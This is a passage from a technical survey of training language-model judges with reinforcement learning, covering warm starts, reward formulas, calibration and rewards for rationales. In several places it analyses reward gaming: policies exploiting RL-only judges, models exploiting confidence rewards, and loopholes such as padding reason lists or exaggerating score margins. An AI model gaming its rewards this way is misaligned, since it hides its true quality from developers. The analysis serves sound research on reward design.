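| Raychev and colleagues, 4B (story pairs) | 60.0 | 64.7 | 83.2 | – |

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, reinforcement learning accounted for most of the full recipe's 5.6-point gain. It added 3.7 points with the plain prompt and 5.0 with the full recipe's prompt. They conclude that "RL training alone is insufficient", but the warm start added only the last 0.6 points, about one standard error for a test of this size.

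They also write that the warm start helped in every category, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 96.3% to 95.2% with it. The largest change was on ordinary chat, where the untrained model scored 95.8%, reinforcement learning alone lowered that to 92.3%, and the full recipe scored 95.3%. So the warm start mainly prevented a loss, and the three-point difference amounts to about eleven pairs. The comparison also isn't quite clean, because only the RL-only judges earned a separate reward for correct formatting.

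In DeepSeek-GRM, the warm start and reinforcement learning can largely substitute for each other. Either one alone added about 2.6 points, and both together added 3.8. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how well the judge did without the warm start.

After DeepSeek's warm start, reinforcement learning helped mostly when the judge ran several times. On a single random sample, the fine-tuned judge averaged 67.8 and the fully trained one 67.9. With eight samples, they reached 69.3 and 70.6. These averages are a poor guide to maths and code, since the whole reinforcement-learning stage added 0.2 points on PPE's checked pairs.

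The warm start seems to help more in work by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. Their gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples of its reasoning and scores, then applied GRPO. Without the fine-tuning, agreement was 0.8 points lower at 4 billion parameters and 3.3 points lower at 8 billion. The test set has only 738 examples, so the smaller gap could be noise. The larger drop at 8 billion also conflicts with the idea that small models need a warm start most.

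Nearly all the improvement in that study came from training on copied reasoning. The fine-tuned judges produced malformed output, such as text that repeated itself or never stopped, 5% to 10% of the time. GRPO cut this to under 1%, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's benefit to that reduction.

They also varied how long the gold judge thought before it scored, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of traces. The judges that copied brief, medium and long thinking wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. The one that copied medium-length thinking did no better than the judge that had copied nothing. (The brief traces also came with a quarter less data.)

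Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, gained more from reinforcement learning alone than from copied reasoning. Their 4-billion-parameter judge compared short stories and began at 60.0% accuracy. Fine-tuning it on its own correct judgments (STaR) raised accuracy to 60.7%, copying the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised it to 64.7%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 83.2% without any copying. They did not report a run that combined copying with GRPO, so starting from copied reasoning might have helped here too.

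### Why the studies might disagree

The results most likely disagree because the traces came from the model that produced the labels in one case and from an unrelated model in the other. This is an inference, since none of these papers compared the two kinds of trace on the same labels. In the Meta and Yale study, gpt-oss-120b wrote both the labels and the reasoning, so its traces contain the considerations that produced the scores. For the story pairs, the labels came from a judge fine-tuned on Reddit votes, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. The traces came instead from a general-purpose Qwen model that had probably never learned what Reddit readers vote for. A judge trained on those traces could pick up a way of discussing stories, but it had to learn the readers' taste from the labels.

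RM-R1 lies between these cases. Claude agreed with the labels on about three-quarters of the pairs, and the labels reflect fairly ordinary ideas of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

The room for improvement differed too. The story judge began only 10 points above guessing, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model behind RM-R1 already judged 85.8% of RewardBench correctly, which left no room for a 23-point gain. The amount of copying may also matter. A judge that has copied 164,000 of its examiner's traces two or three times has little left to learn from the examiner's labels, whereas RM-R1 copied 8,700 traces once.

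STaR's poor result fits the earlier arithmetic about filters. With two possible verdicts and a model that is right 60% of the time, many of the correct verdicts are lucky guesses, and the model learns very little from training on them.

### What happens during training

Chen and colleagues tracked two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1. In the run without a warm start, the judgments grew steadily longer, and the reward dropped sharply near the end. The run with a warm start began with longer judgments, which shortened for a while and then lengthened again, and its reward rose smoothly throughout.

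They suggest that the collapse may come from overfitting. That explanation is doubtful if the curve shows the reward on training pairs, as it appears to, because overfitting normally raises training reward while accuracy on new pairs falls. Unstable updates seem more likely, as do judgments that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict.

The collapse also doesn't happen in all RL-only training. Raychev and colleagues tested their judge every 50 steps, and its score rose each time, from 59.7% at the start to 82.3% at step 300. It needed about 100 steps, or 1,600 inputs, to match the judge that had copied the larger Qwen model. The 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model improved steadily on RewardBench even during extended training, although starting from a reasoning model may have helped.

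Judgments usually get longer during training even when nothing in the training encourages it. JudgeLRM's judgments lengthened at both model sizes, and the larger model wrote more. When Chen and colleagues added a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty for hitting the limit, agreement with people stayed at 78.3%, but the F1 score, which balances precision and recall across the possible verdicts, fell from 75.1 to 71.3. Room to reason is still useful, though. RM-R1's average accuracy rose as the token limit increased from 512 to 8,192, with a separate model trained for each limit.

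The content of the traces also changes. *Reward Reasoning Model* counts certain words and phrases in the 32-billion-parameter judge's output before and after training. Self-checking words, such as "wait" and "verify", appeared in 63% of judgments after training, up from 53%. Words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", rose from 34% to 41%, and phrases about breaking the problem down fell from 17% to 8%. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, so these counts are stronger evidence of a change in style than of a change in reasoning.

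The published settings agree on the learning rate and on little else.

| Judge | Learning rate | Samples per input | KL coefficient | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 from instruction-tuned models, 7B / 14B / 32B | 1e-6 / 7e-7 / 5e-7 | 7 | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| RM-R1 from reasoning models, 7B / 14B / 32B | 1e-6 / 1e-6 / 8e-7 | 7 | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 7B / 32B | 1e-6 / 5e-7 | 16 | 0.001 | 128 |
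| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3 judges | 1e-6 | 8 | 0 | 2,048 |
| Raychev and colleagues, story judges | 1e-6 | 8 | 0.00003 | 16 |

Larger models generally get a lower learning rate. JudgeLRM is an exception, with 3e-7 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1e-6 for the 7-billion one.

Opinions differ most about the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tried one and dropped it because it didn't help, whereas DeepSeek increased its own. These results may be compatible, since DeepSeek used the penalty in place of a format reward, while the Meta and Yale judges lost a point for every invalid score.

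A warm start also makes the penalty more useful, because the penalty then keeps the judge close to the copied style of judging rather than to an ordinary chat model.

### Choosing a starting point

A developer with access to a stronger model should first measure how often that model agrees with the training labels. A few hundred pairs are enough for a rough estimate. If it agrees much more often than the starting model, its traces are worth copying, and they are most useful when the same model produced the labels. Training on 8,700 traces raised RM-R1's RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.0% before any reinforcement learning, so a first attempt doesn't need hundreds of thousands of traces. If the stronger model agrees with the labels hardly more often than the starting model, the money is better spent on reinforcement learning.

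The teacher's reasoning has to be visible, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b. It also makes sense to keep the traces in which the teacher found the right verdict unaided, and to save most of the pairs it got wrong for reinforcement learning, which needs only the label. Hinted traces are riskiest for maths and code, where shortcuts were most common.

Once the reasoning traces exist, training a judge to copy them takes less compute than reinforcement learning. In the Meta and Yale study, two or three passes over the traces took roughly 160 to 240 GPU-hours, and the 100 to 200 steps of GRPO that worked best took 640 to 1,280. But after copying alone, the judge failed to give a usable score up to one time in ten.

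Without a stronger model to copy from, reinforcement learning alone is a reasonable default for a judge that will compare or rank answers. At 14 billion parameters and above, a model already trained to reason is a good starting point, particularly for maths and code. For a small judge of everyday chat, an instruction-tuned model looks safer. If the starting model often breaks the output format, fine-tuning it on correct judgments it made without hints is an easy fix. In DeepSeek-GRM, the warm start as a whole still added 1.2 points after reinforcement learning.

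An RL-only run needs regular checkpoints in case the reward collapses, and held-out pairs for choosing among them. Those pairs should not come from a benchmark on which the developer plans to report scores. Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's final models by RewardBench accuracy, which probably inflates J1's score on that benchmark slightly.

The case for starting from copied reasoning is stronger if the judge will be used to train another model, because the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with RL-only judges learned to exploit those judges.

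## Rewarding the verdict

Reinforcement learning needs a program that assigns a reward to each finished judgment. In most systems, the program checks only whether the verdict is right. Some developers also reward scores close to the labelled ones, a wide margin between the two responses, or following the output format. The choice of reward matters most when the judge is unsure, because it determines which kind of guess gets the highest reward.

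### Right or wrong

Let $l$ be the label for a pair and $\hat l$ the judge's verdict. RM-R1 and the Reward Reasoning Model both use

$$R=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \hat l=l\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

J1 gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, which has the same effect under GRPO. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of reward as the dominant way to train judges.

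DeepSeek-GRM, which gives scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$, earns its reward only if the best response scores strictly highest. If the labels mark response $j$ as the best, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_j>\max_{i\ne j}S_i\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the judge scores a single response, it receives a reward of +1 only if its score exactly matches the label, so a score that is slightly off gets no more reward than one that is far off.

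These rewards are easy to compute and work with any preference dataset, but they train a judge to give the same verdict every time, even when it is unsure. Suppose many pairs look alike to the judge, and the first response is better in 60% of them. Always picking the first response makes the judge right 60% of the time, while picking it 60% of the time makes the judge right only 52% of the time. Training therefore favours the same verdict on every run, so the split of votes across repeated runs becomes a worse measure of how uncertain it is which response is better.

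### JudgeLRM's four terms

JudgeLRM's training pairs come with GPT-4's scores for both responses, so a program can check more than their order. The judge writes scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ from 1 to 10, and the labelled scores are $s_1^*$ and $s_2^*$. With $D=|s_1-s_1^*|+|s_2-s_2^*|$ for the total error, the reward that Chen and colleagues designed is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{order}}+R_{\text{close}}+R_{\text{margin}}$$

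- $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a well-formed output, −0.5 if a score falls outside the scale, and −1 for severe formatting errors.
- $R_{\text{order}}$ is 2 if $s_1-s_2$ has the same sign as $s_1^*-s_2^*$, and −1.5 otherwise.
- $R_{\text{close}}$ is 1 if $D=0$, 0.6 if the order is right and $D$ is at most 2, and 0 otherwise.
- $R_{\text{margin}}$ is 0.2 if the order is right and $|s_1-s_2|\ge|s_1^*-s_2^*|$, and 0 otherwise.

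The table works out the reward when the labelled scores are 8 and 5.

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 6, 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 10 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

A judge gets more reward for overstating the gap between the responses than for understating it. The answers (9, 5) and (7, 5) are each one point off, but the first, with the wider gap, gets 0.2 more. Chen and colleagues call the margin term a confidence reward, but it adds a bonus for a wide gap when the verdict is right and no penalty when the verdict is wrong, since (1, 10) gets the same −0.5 as (5, 8).

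A judge that can identify the winner but not the size of the gap should therefore exaggerate the gap. If the labelled scores are equally likely to be (8, 7), (8, 6) or (8, 5), the middle answer, (8, 6), gets an average reward of 3.87, while (8, 5), which has the widest gap, gets 3.93.

Differences this small are mostly harmless in a group with both right and wrong verdicts, because getting the order right is worth 3.5 points. But GRPO rescales each group's rewards by their spread. If all eight judgments get the order right, four with (9, 5) and four with (7, 5), their advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in an even split between right and wrong verdicts. A judge with a right-or-wrong reward thus learns nothing from easy pairs, but JudgeLRM can keep learning from them. It learns GPT-4's scoring scale and a habit of wide margins.

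Chen and colleagues tested the closeness and margin terms by removing both at once. On PandaLM, the test set with human labels, F1 fell from 75.05 to 70.36 and agreement with people fell from 78.28% to 75.78%. With about 1,000 test pairs, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could account for part of the drop in agreement.

Most of the loss in F1 involves ties. About 10% of the test pairs are labeled as ties. When Chen and colleagues left those out and counted a predicted tie as a vote for the first response, the F1 scores were 83.47 with the two terms and 82.44 without them. So the terms seem to help only a little with picking the better response, and more with deciding whether there is one. That makes sense because the judge can declare a tie only by giving equal scores, which requires a consistent scale. The closeness term is probably responsible for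 most of the benefit, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the margin term.

### Squared error for a single score

The judges that Liu and colleagues trained at Meta and Yale give one response a whole-number score $\hat s$ from 0 to 9, and a stronger model supplies the target $s$. Their reward shrinks with the square of the error:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } \hat s \text{ is invalid}\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

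The 81 is the largest possible squared error, so the reward for a valid score is between 0 and 1. If the target is 7, the reward is 1 for a score of 7, 0.99 for a 6, 0.89 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 0.

Squared error favours the average of the plausible scores, so a judge that thinks a response is equally likely to deserve a 4 or an 8 does best to answer 6. Under DeepSeek-GRM's exact-match rule, a 6 would never earn the reward, so the judge should pick 4 or 8. The average is usually more useful for ranking, but a reader can't tell whether a 6 is a compromise or a score the judge was certain of.

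The formula also helps explain why reinforcement learning mainly fixed these judges' malformed output. Suppose four of eight judgments give the exact score, three are one point off, and one is malformed. Their advantages are +0.39, +0.37 and −2.65, respectively. The malformed output widens the group's spread so much that exact scores and near misses get almost the same advantage. At the start of training, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed. If such failures are independent, 34% to 57% of groups contain at least one, and the judge learns mostly about format from those groups.

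### Format rewards, penalties and length bonuses

Whitehouse and colleagues tried two additions to the reward for the 8-billion-parameter J1, a penalty for wrong verdicts and a bonus for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The table gives accuracy in percent. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, the judge must choose correctly with the two responses in both orders to be counted as correct.

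| Reward | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checked labels | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right verdict | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 | 73.4 | 48.3 |
| With a penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.0 | 59.1 | 85.4 | 44.9 | 70.8 | 42.0 |
| With a format reward | 60.2 | 58.3 | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 49.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that rewarding only correct verdicts works best and that both additions make results slightly worse. But the penalty should make no difference for well-formed judgments, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it, so the differences in the table must come from malformed outputs or from chance.

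The reward for malformed outputs could matter, but Whitehouse and colleagues don't specify it or the size of the penalty. If a malformed output earns the same as a wrong verdict, the two rewards are equivalent. If it earns 0 while a wrong verdict earns −1, a judge that is more likely to be wrong than right earns more on average by giving no readable verdict.

Chance could explain much of the rest. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so the fall from 48.3% to 42.0% is a difference of 13 pairs, or about 1.3 standard errors. The score on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, rose 2.9 points. The choice of test pairs is less likely to explain the 2.6-point drop on RM-Bench, but two training runs with identical settings can also produce different scores, and Whitehouse and colleagues report a single result for each reward.

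Format rewards cancel for a similar reason. Once every output is well formed, the bonus adds the same amount to every judgment in a group, and GRPO subtracts it again. Chen and colleagues found that a format reward made no significant difference to RM-R1, which had already learned the format from its warm start. For their judges without a warm start, they used

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

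with 1 or 0 for each term. A format reward is therefore worth having when the starting model often breaks the format, and is mostly redundant afterwards.

A bonus for length is riskier, because it can keep affecting training after the format is right. The one that Chen and colleagues tried on JudgeLRM is

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0.2 & \text{if the reasoning exceeds 120 tokens}\\ -1 & \text{if it reaches the token limit}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

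With this bonus, overall agreement on PandaLM stayed the same, but F1 fell to 71.34 and average recall over the three outcomes (first better, second better, tie) fell from 75.74 to 69.19. If a tenth of the pairs are ties, the share of ties the judge recognised would have fallen from roughly 69% to roughly 43%, while its recall on the other pairs rose slightly. Perhaps a judge that has to keep writing eventually finds some difference between the responses and picks a winner instead of calling a tie.

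Whitehouse and colleagues got a similar result when they trained J1 with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for less predictable output. J1's judgments became longer and more repetitive, and its accuracy fell on all six test sets.

### Ties and the size of a difference

A judge that can only choose between two answers can't be rewarded for recognizing a tie. The simplest remedy is to add a tie as a third verdict. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the online retailer Shopee, describes such a judge, based on RM-R1's design and trained on data that include 6,000 tied pairs. Shopee needed ties because the judge compares a policy's answer with a reference answer, and the policy is rewarded if its answer is at least as good. The judge clearly beat its baseline on Shopee's own tests, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of the tied pairs.

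When "tie" is a third possible verdict, the judge should still choose the label it considers most likely, so it shouldn't use "tie" to express doubt. Suppose it gives the first response a 45% chance of being labelled better, the second 40%, and a tie 15%. Its expected reward is highest if it names the first response. A tie will rarely be the most likely label if the training data contain few ties.

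JudgeLRM's reward handles ties through the scores. If the labelled scores are 7 and 7, an answer of (6, 6) earns 3.8 while (7, 8) earns −0.5, even though the second answer is closer to the labels.

A plain verdict also doesn't show how much better one response is than the other. *RRC* (2026) argues that when a judge's scores serve as rewards for another model, the difference between two rewards should be proportional to the difference in quality. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't train a judge to scale its scores this way. For that, developers need labels that record the size of the difference.

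*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) supplies such labels for about 40,000 pairs. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The paper keeps the three ratings that agreed best, drops pairs where even those differed by more than 2, and rounds the average. Some averages rounded to zero, and the paper leaves those ties out of reward-model training.

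NVIDIA built on this work to train the judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gives each response a helpfulness score $h_1$ or $h_2$ from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking $k$ from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). With stars for the labels, its reward is

$$R=-10\,I_{\text{format}}-|h_1-h_1^*|-|h_2-h_2^*|-|k-k^*|$$

where $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a malformed output and 0 otherwise. A perfect judgment earns 0.

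This reward can be higher for a slightly wrong verdict than for a right but greatly exaggerated one. Suppose the labels are 4 and 3 for helpfulness and 3 for the ranking, so the first response is slightly better. A judge that answers 3, 4 and 4 picks the wrong response and gets −3. A judge that answers 5, 1 and 1 picks the right one and gets −5. JudgeLRM's reward would be much higher for the second judge. NVIDIA's choice suits a judge whose scores will train a policy, because a large false gap can do more damage there than a small reversal. For a judge that only picks winners, it spends training effort on matching the exact scores when only their order matters.

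The separate ranking, $k$, also breaks ties between the two helpfulness scores. When they are equal, a program adds $3.5-k$ to the first and $k-3.5$ to the second, so two scores of 4 with a ranking of 3 become 4.5 and 3.5. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rose steadily during training, and NVIDIA used the same general method for the judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). This shows that the reward works, but not that it works better than a right-or-wrong reward on the same pairs.

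### Rewarding accurate confidence

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes how a developer can then accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person or a more expensive judge. *R3* (2025) suggests that policy training may have been disappointing because poorly calibrated scores gave GRPO noisy or biased advantages, but its comparison doesn't test this directly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that the reports on DeepSeek-GRM and on the judges behind DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 don't state whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

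One way to train for calibration comes from question answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, its reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a stated probability is from the actual outcome. For a judge, a verdict given with 90% confidence would score 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. If the verdict is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. A judge with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the judge still maximizes its expected reward by choosing the more likely winner.

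*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty is squared because a logarithmic one would let a model score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. An honest attempt with even odds would score $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average. A judge that must choose between two responses can't exploit this, because knowing which verdict is wrong means knowing which is right. But it could if it were also allowed to answer "tie" and the training data contained no ties, since "tie" would always be wrong. Other loopholes may remain, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets.

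GRPO's normalisation creates a further problem. A well-calibrated judge might state about 70% confidence on many similar pairs and be right on 70% of them. On each pair, its judgments agree on the verdict but differ slightly in confidence. Raising the confidence by a small $\epsilon$ adds about $0.6\epsilon$ to the reward when the verdict is right and subtracts about $1.4\epsilon$ when it is wrong. These effects cancel over all the pairs, because $0.7\times0.6=0.3\times1.4$.

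Dividing by each group's standard deviation removes the 0.6 and the 1.4, leaving only the direction. The more confident judgments then gain on 70% of the pairs and lose by the same amount on 30%, so the stated confidence drifts towards 100%. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so it is the better choice for a developer who adds a Brier term.

Calibrating the judge after training, without changing the reward, may be simpler. *Calibrating LLM Judges* uses a small linear model to predict from the judge's internal states whether its verdict is right. The resulting estimates were better calibrated than those from asking the judge for its confidence or sampling it several times, and needed about a tenth of the compute. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a pairwise judge's confidence for many groups of responses at once, such as those written by models from the judge's own family, and also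 reports better predictions.

Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrate a model that gives a probability that an answer is correct without writing any reasoning. They average over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on 1,024 labelled answers:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

On answers that a policy wrote during its own training, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.074. A judge with the same underlying model and the same correction, but using ordinary next-token probabilities, had an average gap of 0.141. The model was overconfident on problems that the policy usually failed, giving an average probability of 28% when only 17% of the answers were correct. A developer who calibrates a judge on ordinary pairs should check it again on hard ones.

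### Matching the reward to the label

The choice of reward depends largely on the available labels. Under any reward below, a malformed output should score no higher than a wrong verdict.

| Label | Suitable reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses is better | 1 for the right verdict, 0 otherwise | J1, RM-R1, *Reward Reasoning Model* |
| Which is better, or a tie | The same, with "tie" as a third verdict and enough tied pairs to learn from | *Each Prompt Matters* |
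| Which of several responses is best | 1 if the best response scores strictly highest, 0 otherwise | DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues |
| One response marked correct or incorrect | 1 for an exact match, 0 otherwise | DeepSeek-GRM |
| A score for one response | 1 minus the scaled squared error | The Meta and Yale judges |
| Scores for two responses | A large reward for the right order and a small one for closeness | JudgeLRM, without its margin bonus |
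| Scores and strength of preference | Minus the total distance from the labels | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Any right-or-wrong label, when the judge must state its confidence | Correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, without dividing by the standard deviation | *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for question answering |

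## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A reward for the correct verdict does not depend on how the judge reached it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that their presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response offers sympathy and a few tips in a bulleted list. The other mentions the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge picks the first response because bullet points are easy to scan. That verdict matches the label, so the judge gets the full reward, and GRPO makes the whole judgment more likely, including the reasoning about bullet points.

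This problem is much smaller in maths training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check maths solutions against reference solutions, and judges' comments on preference pairs against human annotators' comments. Correct maths answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, but correct verdicts came with flawed comments 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. A comment counted as flawed if it missed the annotators' main points, so some of these comments may have given sound reasons that the annotators didn't mention.

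### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team tried to fix this by rewarding judges for giving the same reasons people give. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair of responses into separate points, merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks. For testing, the team kept 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each, divided equally among code, science, general and multilingual requests. They checked 93 pairs by hand and found that the points reflected the original comments.

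The judge lists its reasons before its verdict, and a second language model matches them to the human points. Each match gets a score from 0 to 1. A reason that calls a response illogical without locating the fault scores 0. Each reason can match only one human point, so one broad remark can't count as a match for several. The rationale consistency of a judgment is the sum of its match scores divided by the number of human points.

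In one test pair, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators preferred response B and made four points: A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit, while B omits the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 made every point except the one about hashtags and scored 75%. o3-mini praised B's emoji and the heading that labeled its ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't check the ads' length and scored 0%.

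The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4 over the whole test set. o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two picked the preferred response about equally often.

### The combined reward

For training, Wang and colleagues score the list of reasons by average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. Let $H$ be the number of human points. Let $m_k$ be 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and let $P_k$ be the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is

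$$R=\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\,m_k\right)\times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

Take the two emails about the kitchen tap again. Suppose annotators gave three reasons for rejecting the second email: it doesn't ask for a repair, it describes a repair that never happened, and it leaves the landlord unaware that the tap still leaks. The judge picks the right email and gives four reasons:

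1. The second email doesn't ask for a repair (a match).
2. The first email is friendlier (no match).
3. The second email describes a repair that never happened (a match).
4. The first email is better organised (no match).

The first reason contributes $1/1$ and the third contributes $2/3$, so the reward is $(1+0.67)/3=0.56$. The reward would have been 0.67 if the two matching reasons had come first and second, and 0.28 if they had come third and fourth. If the verdict had been wrong, the same list would have received a reward of zero.

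With this reward, GRPO can learn from a group of eight correct verdicts, which would normally provide no signal, because the judgments with better reasons get positive advantages. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets the same reward as a wrong one. If one judgment out of eight gets a reward of 0.56 and the rest get 0, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38, even those with the right verdict.

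The formula also has a loophole. An irrelevant reason lowers the score only by reducing the value of matching reasons that come after it. A judge can therefore add extra reasons to the end of its list without penalty, and its score rises if one of them matches.

### What the controlled comparison found

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with the combined reward. Everything else in the training stayed the same. The table gives accuracy in percent.

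| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| 14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| 30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

The gains on JudgeBench are about 32 of the 350 pairs for the smaller judge and 22 for the larger. Chance in the choice of test pairs could explain some of the larger judge's gain, but it is unlikely to explain why both judges improved on both benchmarks.

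During training, the two rewards led to almost the same agreement with the labels, but the judge trained with the combined reward seems to have learned something that carried over better to new pairs. Policies trained with that judge also did better.

Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Such a reward does not depend on the verdict, so a good list of reasons reinforces whatever verdict follows it.

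### How reasons deteriorate when only the verdict counts

Training on the verdict alone made the judge's reasons worse. The table gives rationale consistency on the HelpSteer3 test pairs and on 207 creative-writing pairs that a different group of annotators labelled. The last column is the share of the judge's reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing | One-sided praise |
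|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 | 17.8% |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 | 62.0% |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 | 0.05% |

After verdict-only training, the judge more often wrote that one response was "more detailed", or that code had a logical error, without saying where. Wang and colleagues suggest that careful checking takes effort and barely raises the reward, so the judge comes to rely on surface cues instead. With the combined reward, 98.7% of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence.

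The near disappearance of one-sided praise is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems when it split up the annotators' comments, so the judge had little to gain from praising anything. The creative-writing scores are a better test of whether the improvement generalises, because all the reasons used in training came from HelpSteer3. On creative writing, the combined reward prevented the decline but raised consistency only slightly above its starting level.

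Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in a separate experiment. They measured how often a correct verdict came with reasons that missed the decisive point. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, verdict-only training raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9%, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The share also rose by about nine points on each of two other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the changes were small, and the share fell by about a point on HelpSteer3. The decline is therefore common, but its size depends on the model and the training data.

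### Bonuses, gates and penalties

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) gives a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main criticisms overlap enough with the annotators'. A wrong verdict gets 0 whatever the reasons. Unlike the Qwen team's product of the two signals, this reward always ranks a correct verdict above a wrong one.

The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven test sets. The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven scores it lists with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is probably 1.9 points. Also giving credit for good reasons when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%.

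In an earlier paper, *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to check answers sentence by sentence, using a bonus for an intermediate judgment. They found that reinforcement learning on correctness alone made the judge worse.

Lai and colleagues give the judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model, the MetaRM, finds that the judge's reasons cover the decisive point in a reference explanation. Otherwise the reward is 0. On HelpSteer3, this reward lowered the share of correct verdicts that had the wrong reasons to 29.2% at 14 billion parameters. Accuracy improved less. Compared with verdict-only training, it was 0.8 points higher on HelpSteer3, 3.9 points higher on RewardBench 2 and unchanged on PPE's human preferences.

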